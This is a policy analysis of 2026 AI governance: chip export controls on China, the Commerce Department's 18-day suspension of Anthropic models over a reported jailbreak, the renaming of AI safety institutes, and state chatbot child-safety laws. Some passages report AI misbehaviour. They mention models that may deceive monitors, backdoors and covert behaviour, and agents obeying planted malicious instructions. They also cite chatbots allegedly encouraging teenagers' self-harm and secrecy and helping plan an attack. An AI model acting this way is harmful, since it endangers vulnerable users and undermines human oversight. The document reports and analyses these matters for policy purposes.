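No one knows how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused. American companies also had more money, an earlier start and a larger pool of experienced researchers. The controls took effect weeks before ChatGPT's release, so there is hardly any earlier period for comparison. The chip shortage may also have led Chinese developers to work more efficiently and close part of the gap, in which case the controls had a smaller effect than the shortage would suggest.

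The effort Chinese companies make to get chips is better evidence that the controls bind. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia computing power outside China before Washington tightens the rules. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang admitted at the December hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Companies would not go to this trouble for chips they could easily do without. Yet every smuggled or rented chip also weakens the controls, so the same facts support both sides. Congress has treated them as a reason to close the loopholes, which is reasonable if the controls are worth having.

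### The competition frame at home

The argument that America must stay ahead of China supports both chip controls and leaving American developers alone. In September 2026, after industry leaders had given dire warnings about frontier models, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that there could be no moratorium on developing AI "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two months later, Johnson told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to win a race, but they conflict if the purpose of the lead is to let American developers proceed more cautiously.

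Johnson's remark is weaker evidence about the frame's power than it appears. He also said that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called the issue a hoax. Politicians who don't believe in the danger don't need China as a reason to do nothing about it. They may use the frame to answer voters who do believe in it, since polls find most Americans willing to accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules. The China argument is also much stronger against a moratorium than against testing, because a long halt could use up the whole lead, while a few weeks of tests would use up very little of it.

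An earlier decision, which removed oversight of frontier models in the name of competition, is more damaging to the view that competition and safety go together. In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed another order, which treated the Biden policy as an obstacle to "global leadership". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the change of policy ended a scheme under which the Commerce Department collected the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

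Safety advocates are hardly to blame for that. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Leicht writes that the rush to add lines about China to policy proposals began after Trump's re-election. The administration would have used the argument even if advocates hadn't adopted it. By adopting it, advocates risked their ability to object, because it is hard to ask for a delay after a year of arguing that nothing matters more than beating China.

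The hearing in December showed how the chip coalition manages this disagreement. Scott said that "sitting this race out is not an option". Warren wanted to rein in "unlimited development" of AI and promised to fight for that in the next Congress, but added that people could support chip controls whatever their view of AI regulation. The coalition holds because its bills leave out rules on American developers, on which its members disagree. That makes the chip measures easier to pass, but it also means their passage is almost no evidence of how many votes there are for such rules.

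### Whether the chip bills displaced something better

Several bills on frontier models were before Congress in September 2026. One by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control. Another, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Roll Call found that none of the safety bills had enough support to advance, while the chip bills were already on their way into the defence package.

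The main obstacles to the safety bills were unrelated to the chip bills, although that contrast looks like displacement. Trump opposed restrictions on American AI companies. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked a leading House bill because it would override state laws. Republicans wanted industry to take the lead, while Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted stronger federal standards with independent testing. Dropping the chip bills would have resolved none of these disagreements. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mentioned the tight timetable and other priorities, so lack of time played some part. But the chip measures used little extra floor time because they were part of a bill that the Senate had to take up anyway.

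A defence bill shaped by rivalry with China can also carry safety provisions on advanced AI. The previous year's act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, made up of senior defence officials, to forecast AI development and plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Lawfare reports that the committee's duties include forming policies to reduce the risks. This is a small gain, because the committee has no power over AI developers, but negotiators kept it in the same bill from which they removed the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure.

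The most plausible alternative to the chip bills in 2026 was therefore no new chip law and no frontier oversight. Compared with that, the package does a little to address catastrophic risk. It slows the spread of frontier development and may produce tools for verifying a future agreement, but it does nothing about a dangerous model built in California. The worked example of seven developers also suggests that the benefit could easily vanish if the controls make both countries hurry.

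The Blackwell ban has an 18-month limit. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban could lapse as early as mid-2028, and Congress would have to decide whether to renew it. Legislators could then ask what American companies had done with the time, and a sponsor could offer renewal in exchange for testing requirements. They could equally spend that debate on smuggling, as they have this one.

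Continuity would still be an improvement on the record so far. The diffusion framework, the only rule in the series that restricted frontier models themselves, lasted four months. A statute is harder to withdraw than a department's rule, and the officials who track chips under it will have reasons to defend their work. But they will be experts in where chips go, and a law on testing models would need different expertise.

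### The directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control on models rather than chips. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Two days later Anthropic announced that the department had ordered it to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

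The order applied even inside the United States, following an old principle in American export law that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. To comply, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user of a product with hundreds of millions of them. It shut the models down instead, so Americans also lost access, although the order did not cover them.

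According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful requests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that other models on the market posed the same risk and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. The models had been restricted for 18 days.

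For those 18 days, a trade rule served partly as frontier oversight. The government identified a possible danger in a particular frontier model, stopped its use and reviewed it before letting it return. Few proposed laws would give an agency that much power, and no state frontier law had been used in a similar way. A model that nobody can reach can't help anyone carry out an attack, and in this respect the directive briefly did more against misuse than any of the chip controls.

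The order was poorly suited to the other dangers. It restricted use of the models by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American. It let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models internally, where a loss of control might well begin. It set no test for the models to pass and no standard for other developers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls for checking users' nationality, whereas an oversight law would have had them check their models.

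The department also lacked information it might once have had. Biden's order had required test results that, according to Just Security, were meant to reveal this kind of risk. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary framework for federal oversight of advanced models. With no binding procedure to follow, officials used the powers they already had, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of a trade agency asked to deal with AI.

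It is harder to tell which framing led to the directive. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature". If they are right, a direct warning about catastrophic risk led to a trade restriction, whereas the usual account is that trade arguments crowd out such warnings. But Amodei had asked for testing by independent experts, and the result was a ban based on citizenship. Even a direct warning could not determine the remedy once it reached an office that regulated mainly through licences.

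Others saw the move as inconsistent. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China while cutting off America's closest allies from a model many of them used to protect critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". If allied governments respond by building their own frontier models, the directive will have increased the number of developers that chip controls are meant to limit.

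The length of the review also bears on Johnson's argument. It took 18 days, a small part of a seven-month lead, and the most capable American models returned to the market when it ended. Reviewing a model for a few weeks before release would set its developer back somewhat, but it would not make the United States lose the race to China as long as every American developer faced the same delay.

Politicians have since disagreed about whether the government's informal power over AI companies is enough. In September Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them, and that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Hawley approved of the administration doing some informal testing, but wanted a law to make sure it continued.

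## From "AI safety" to "AI security"

In June 2025, the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The British government had done the same to its own institute that February. Unlike an export rule, a new name doesn't require anyone to do anything, so it affects policy only through how people respond to it. Officials may stop working on dangers that the old name covered, or the new name may protect their work from politicians who disliked the old one.

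### What the two words cover

English speakers generally use "safety" for protection from any harm, including accidents and faulty machines, and "security" for protection from an adversary. The Center for AI Policy points out that people talk about aviation safety when they fear a plane might fail and airport security when they fear an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, so the British change of name almost disappears in translation.

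Catastrophic risk includes both security and safety problems. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is an adversary, so that danger belongs under security. If a model that helps run an electricity grid fails in unusual weather, there is no adversary, so that danger belongs under safety. Loss of control is harder to place because nobody is attacking from outside, but the model itself can count as the adversary. Some safety researchers already treat it as one in a field they call AI control, where they design monitoring on the assumption that a model may be trying to deceive them.

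Within a few years, people have stopped applying "AI safety" to some of what it covered, started applying it to other things, and replaced it with another term. Replacing the term may or may not change what they do.

"Safety" has an older meaning in engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define it as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, even when the system does what its designers intended. In AI research, the word came to mean largely alignment and the dangerous abilities of models. Politicians then widened the meaning. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. In London that November, Kamala Harris, then vice president,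 asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health cover was not "existential" for him. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, there was overwhelming pressure at the time to include bias and ethics in "AI safety".

The word "safety" also came to mean child protection and content moderation. At a company that runs a chatbot, the safety team often decides which requests the bot should refuse, such as those for slurs, sexual material or advice on self-harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 similarly covers illegal content and what children see. The Center for AI Policy noticed that for some people "AI safety" now included emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. An American conservative hearing "AI safety" could reasonably think of moderators deleting opinions, and a campaigner against extinction risk would have had to explain that they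 meant something else.

The meaning of "security" has widened too. The British institute's new remit includes fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which most people would not call threats to national security. They seem to have qualified because both involve a perpetrator. So one part of child protection moved from "safety" to "security", while unintended harm, such as a chatbot harming a lonely teenager, stayed outside the remit.

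### The sequence of names

| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Reflects its focus on serious risks with security implications |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Innovators should be free of "censorship and regulations" |
| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | Reflects wider goals, including innovation and adoption |
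| 29 September 2026 | "Artificial intelligence", in federal documents | "Super Intelligence" | Better captures the technology's promise and growing capabilities |

The international summits dropped "safety" from their titles earlier. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The new title made little difference to the substance in Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. British ministers still called it the "Seoul AI Safety Summit" in a statement that the UK Parliament published before their own institute changed its name.

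The Paris meeting did change direction. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, at a security conference in Munich, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute. In Transformer's view, the main motive was to please Trump, though the case for separating catastrophic risk from AI ethics predated his election. If that is right, the British government chose the frame, and safety advocates mostly had to decide whether to welcome it.

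### The British institute since the change

When the institute opened in November 2023, it planned to evaluate capabilities that could help people do harm, such as biological and cyber skills; effects on society; the safety and security of AI systems; and loss of control. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The release also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

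The institute put less emphasis on AI's effects on society. Politico compared versions of its website and found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience". References to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare were gone, and "public accountability" no longer appeared as a reason for testing models. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle presented this as a division of labour, with other parts of the department handling bias through a grant scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That may be so, but a grant scheme doesn't test frontier models before release.

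Loss of control remained on the institute's agenda. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the risk of failing to keep control of "AGI-like systems" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In a statement to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. He took a different tone with an international audience in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" before adding that AI's benefits depended on managing its risks.

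Ministers can easily say such things on the day of an announcement, so the institute's later work is better evidence. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Its largest grant scheme before the name change, announced in 2024, had offered £8.5 million for research on how society could withstand AI's effects. Its funding for alignment therefore grew after the change, even though the new name seems to leave alignment out.

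In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the biological, cyber and software skills of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The AI Security Institute still lists pre-release tests of leading systems among its main tasks. It also recently studied the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. That matters for catastrophic risk because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The institute also published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, so research on social effects did not stop completely.

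The clearest sign that the AI Security Institute still raises loss of control, despite its name, came in November 2026, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their conclusion, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. They believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by seeking an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

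Its resources have grown too. The government gave the taskforce that became the institute £100 million in 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the institute, alongside £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. The institute gets about 29 percent of this £415 million security package, most of which goes to defences against attackers. It employed about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Some of that growth came before the name change, and a government alarmed by more capable models might have funded the rest under any name.

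The remaining gap is in legal power. Before the name change, ministers had promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful systems, and a stronger role for the institute. Kyle said that same February that voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory. Britain still had no such law in December 2026. The new name is a less likely explanation than a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington, since the government could have passed a law requiring security testing just as well as one requiring safety testing. That wish more likely explains both the new name and the missing law.

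In Britain, the concern about catastrophic risk remained under the security frame. The institute's remit no longer includes bias and inequality, and people who care most about those harms have good reason to object. The Center for AI Policy feared that malfunction would also drop out of scope, and it was partly right. Dangerous behaviour by frontier models stayed in, but the new description of the institute's work gave no comparable attention to ordinary failures in power grids or water systems.

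### The American institute since the change

The American institute started with much less money, about $10 million from Congress in 2024, and had less political protection. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) recall that it was founded on two premises, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It was meant to develop measurements for frontier AI, advance the science of testing and coordinate with other countries on reducing risk. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office.

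The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) explained the new name. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge is strange because the institute could not regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a response to the broad meaning of "AI safety", which made testing a model for biological skills sound like the same activity as controlling what it says about politics.

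The duties that follow are closer to the old institute's than Lutnick's remarks suggest. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also works with other agencies, including the Pentagon and the Energy Department, on ways to test models. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing and credited support from both parties, industry and the public.

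The list omits loss of control and alignment. The nearest duty, to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' AI systems. Suppose an American developer asks CAISI to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen and whether it hides its aims from its developers. Officials can run the pathogen test without having to justify it, but to test for hidden aims they would have to argue that this capability may threaten national security and that the risk is "demonstrable". It is hard to demonstrate a danger that has not yet happened, even though the purpose of the test is to prevent it.

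Some of the new duties favour the companies being tested. CAISI is their main point of contact with the government, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. Carvão and colleagues trace this partly to OpenAI, which had proposed turning the institute into a single "front door" to the federal government. They also analysed all 10,068 public comments on the administration's plan for AI. About 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest and responsible AI, while 41 percent of submissions from large technology companies favoured acceleration. People who write to the government about AI are not typical voters, so the figures are better evidence of which organised groups got what they wanted than of public opinion.

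CAISI's published work reflects the new priorities. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This finding is useful for security, and it also helps sell American models. The joint tests of 2024, by contrast, looked for dangerous skills in the best American models. CAISI did continue to work with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their products.

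The consortium of companies and researchers around the institute, which originally had more than 280 member organisations, changed more slowly. NIST gave the new version six task groups, which cover topics including evaluation methods, documentation and testing standards. The group on chemical and biological security is a restart of an earlier one. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests a long lull after the change of government. *The National* noted that the consortium had dropped "safety" from its name to fit the president's action plan. Yet one of the six groups has "bias" in its title, a word that had become unacceptable as a social complaint. The group treats bias as a technical defect, and works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaked information and faulty reasoning so that analysts can rely on language models.

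American concern about catastrophic risk therefore survived in part. Testing for biological and cyber misuse continued, but the official remit no longer included loss of control. Whether this counts as displacement depends on what would have happened otherwise. The administration had already revoked the Biden order behind much of the institute's work and might have closed the institute, and a narrower office is better than none. But if support in Congress and industry was as broad as MacKenzie believed, the institute could perhaps have kept its full remit under a dull name. Either way, safety advocates' choice of words did little to cause the change, which came from the administration's dislike of regulation and of what it took "AI safety" to mean.

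Comparing the two countries also weakens any claim that the vocabulary decided the outcome. Both governments dropped "safety" within four months of each other and made biological weapons and cyberattacks their main concerns. Britain kept working on loss of control because its ministers and the institute's leaders wanted to, and its scientists had the money to do it.

### Calling all of it "Super Intelligence"

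The September 2026 order changed how the government uses "superintelligence", a word that matters even more to the safety movement. Researchers use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, the kind of system they fear losing control of. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". The phrase replaces "artificial intelligence" in the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents, though not in the text of statutes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

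*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines superintelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. The term now includes both spam filters and machines that might escape human control, so advocates who warn about superintelligence have to explain which they mean. A voter who hears Sanders call for a ban on superintelligence could take it as a ban on all AI.

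Nothing suggests the administration intended this. Its stated reason was that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity" and the old name undersold them. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. But on 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". A grander name may make the danger easier to believe, much as headlines about extinction made participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study think AI was more capable.

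The practical effect has been modest so far. Giella found that agencies mostly complied, with lapses. On the page for its AI supply chain programme, the State Department calls it a "Super Intelligence" effort and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 Energy Department science projects in one announcement have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or close to real superintelligence, which would preserve the distinction that safety advocates need. A term that one party treats as a loyalty test is a poor basis for a law that needs votes from both, so sponsors of frontier oversight would do better to define systems by what they can do.

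### Whether the security frame lowers the bar

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that talk of national security and an arms race has lowered the safety standard that AI must meet, above all in military use.

Their argument begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a technical job, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can show whether a system stays within such a limit.

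Industrial safety standards apply the same idea to equipment that must work when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve. For every 100,000 times the equipment is needed, it may fail 1,000 to 10,000 times at the lowest of four levels and 1 to 10 times at the highest.

No government has settled on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used their own judgement instead. These groups cite competition with China and speculative existential risks as reasons to adopt AI quickly, and they borrow terms from safety engineering while changing their meaning. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Some AI developers now use the term for claims that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without quantifying the risk or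 specifying a setting. Military buyers who see the familiar term may wrongly believe that a system has met the traditional standard.

Khlaaf and Myers West think general tests of capability make this worse because they reveal little about any particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli military algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for switched-off phones or children without phones. They add that lower military standards can spread, since military and civilian standards influence each other.

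Defence ministries want to use AI as well as guard against it, so involving them in AI policy can put unreliable systems into weapons and intelligence work, a danger that the usual account of drift misses. The British institute's new partners include the defence ministry's science laboratory. The partners' stated task is to assess the risks of frontier AI, not to buy it, but an institute that depends on military partners may find it awkward to criticise the systems they buy.

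The argument is weaker as a criticism of the change from "safety" to "security". Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI researchers used "safety" even before the change, so changing the name back would not satisfy them. One of their examples of the wrong approach is work on safety cases that the British institute published in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. They also don't show that any threshold for frontier models fell after governments adopted the language of security, because no accepted threshold existed. Their evidence that standards have dropped comes from military systems, which already had standards.

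They also treat dangerous capabilities as largely speculative, but later events weaken that view. Since they wrote, governments have used Anthropic's Mythos model, and Burnham told the parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Capability tests can detect this kind of danger in advance, but they can't show that a model is reliable enough to pick a target, so the criticism stands on that point.

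Transformer took nearly the opposite view on the day of the British announcement. It argued that dropping bias would refocus the institute on catastrophic and existential risks, because Republicans had been ready to sink a whole package over one part they disliked. It considered bias important but politically hopeless for the near future. This argument supports a narrow frame, unlike the usual defence of broadening frames. The broad "AI safety" of 2023 had tried to win allies by including everyone's concerns, but it also attracted the opponents of each concern.

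The British record since then fits that prediction, but the American record fits it only partly. In the United States, removing bias and "censorship" from the agenda protected testing for biological and cyber threats but not work on loss of control, which Republicans had never called censorship. Carvão and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Security problems are easier to document and measure, so an office built around them can neglect slower and more systemic dangers without anyone deciding to. Whether that happens seems to depend on whether people like de Zoete and Burnikell are in a position to raise those dangers.

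Transformer also expected the term "AI safety" to be used much less from then on. In Britain, the term returned in less than two years. When the government announced the institute's extra £120 million in October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that the country would lead the world in "AI safety and security".

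## Child protection and age checks

In American state politics, "AI safety" often means the safety of children who talk to chatbots. Jim Steyer, who runs the watchdog group Common Sense Media, called New York's new chatbot law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Chatbots have become the most common subject of new state AI laws, so if any popular subject has crowded out oversight of frontier models, it is probably this one. But chatbot laws could also help bring about that oversight, because some of the duties they impose resemble the ones safety advocates want for frontier models.

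### The deaths behind the laws

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Her family's lawsuit alleges that chatbots on the Character.AI app manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a chatbot on the same app. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these cases and several others.

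Most of the claims are still allegations, and the Setzer case ended in a settlement. But so many teenagers use chatbots that even rare failures would harm many of them. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey in which 52 percent of people aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to the main AI companies about bots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and told them to hide it from their parents. Legislators can act on these concerns without believing that AI could cause human extinction. A law that prevents such deaths is worth having even if it does nothing about catastrophic risk.

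Some cases involve violence against others. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and court filings allege that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the police. The alleged use of ChatGPT is close to the misuse that safety advocates worry about, though on a much smaller scale. A duty to report serious incidents might have helped.

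### What the laws require

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT can fit that definition. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. If they knew that a user was a minor, they also had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

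The legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same year. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it might amount to a ban, and promised a new bill. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The two organizations shelved the measure after other child safety groups objected to its loopholes and to how the two had pursued it.

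SB 1119, or Adam's Law, built on that measure and takes its name from Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, noting OpenAI's support. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Most of its duties start in July 2027 and apply to operators that let children use their chatbots. These operators must:

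- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, explain how they tested for them, and take reasonable measures to reduce them;
- turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default, along with push notifications, and limit children to one hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings;
- take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and flattering the child excessively;
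- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or connect the child directly with a crisis helpline, when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide;
- undergo an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that, although operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, or their parents can sue for them.

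Legislators softened the bill over the summer. The June draft required annual audits, sent every report to the attorney general and gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Under the final text, the attorney general receives a summary, can request the full report only for cause, and has no duty to share anything with researchers. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the draft as too burdensome. In other states, McQue found technology companies helping to write chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the industry had "killed or gutted" such bills in state after state. Advocates who switch to a popular subject to avoid a fight with industry may therefore face one anyway.

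New York's law mainly prohibits features, and has no system of risk assessments and audits comparable to the one in Adam's Law. From 1 January 2027, it bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18, such as pretending to have human emotions, encouraging secrecy or promoting self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

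In Congress, the most prominent proposal is the GUARD Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), its main provisions would require companies to verify users' ages and tell them that they are talking to a machine, restrict companions that act as a child's friend or partner, and make it a crime to give children access to sexually explicit chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the act unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it in June. In late October, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and the act does not appear to have become law by early December.

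### How an operator learns a user's age

Under Adam's Law, an operator can either apply the children's protections to everyone or determine which users are children. In *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) explain how an operator would determine users' ages.

For an app, whoever sets up the account on a phone or computer enters the user's age. The operating system converts the age into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads and opens the chatbot app, the app requests the user's bracket, and the law then treats the operator as knowing the user's age range.

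In a web browser there may be no signal, and the operator then has to follow rules that the attorney general is writing under an earlier law on social media. The draft rules allow three methods: estimating age from an image of the user's face, checking government identification, or using a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. They do not accept a user's own statement of age. The signal from the operating system, however, is only as reliable as the age someone entered during setup. A teenager using a parent's old tablet could count as an adult in the app but have to pass a face scan in the browser.

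Operators can also exclude children altogether. They then avoid the risk assessments, default settings and audits, and have to do little more than check ages and publish how they do it. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits.

New York requires companies to offer several ways of proving age, at least one of which must not depend solely on government identification. Companies must also delete the age data once they have checked it, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, objected that every user, including adults, would have to go through an age check. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, considers age verification ineffective and says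 legislators have simply copied it from social media bills. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

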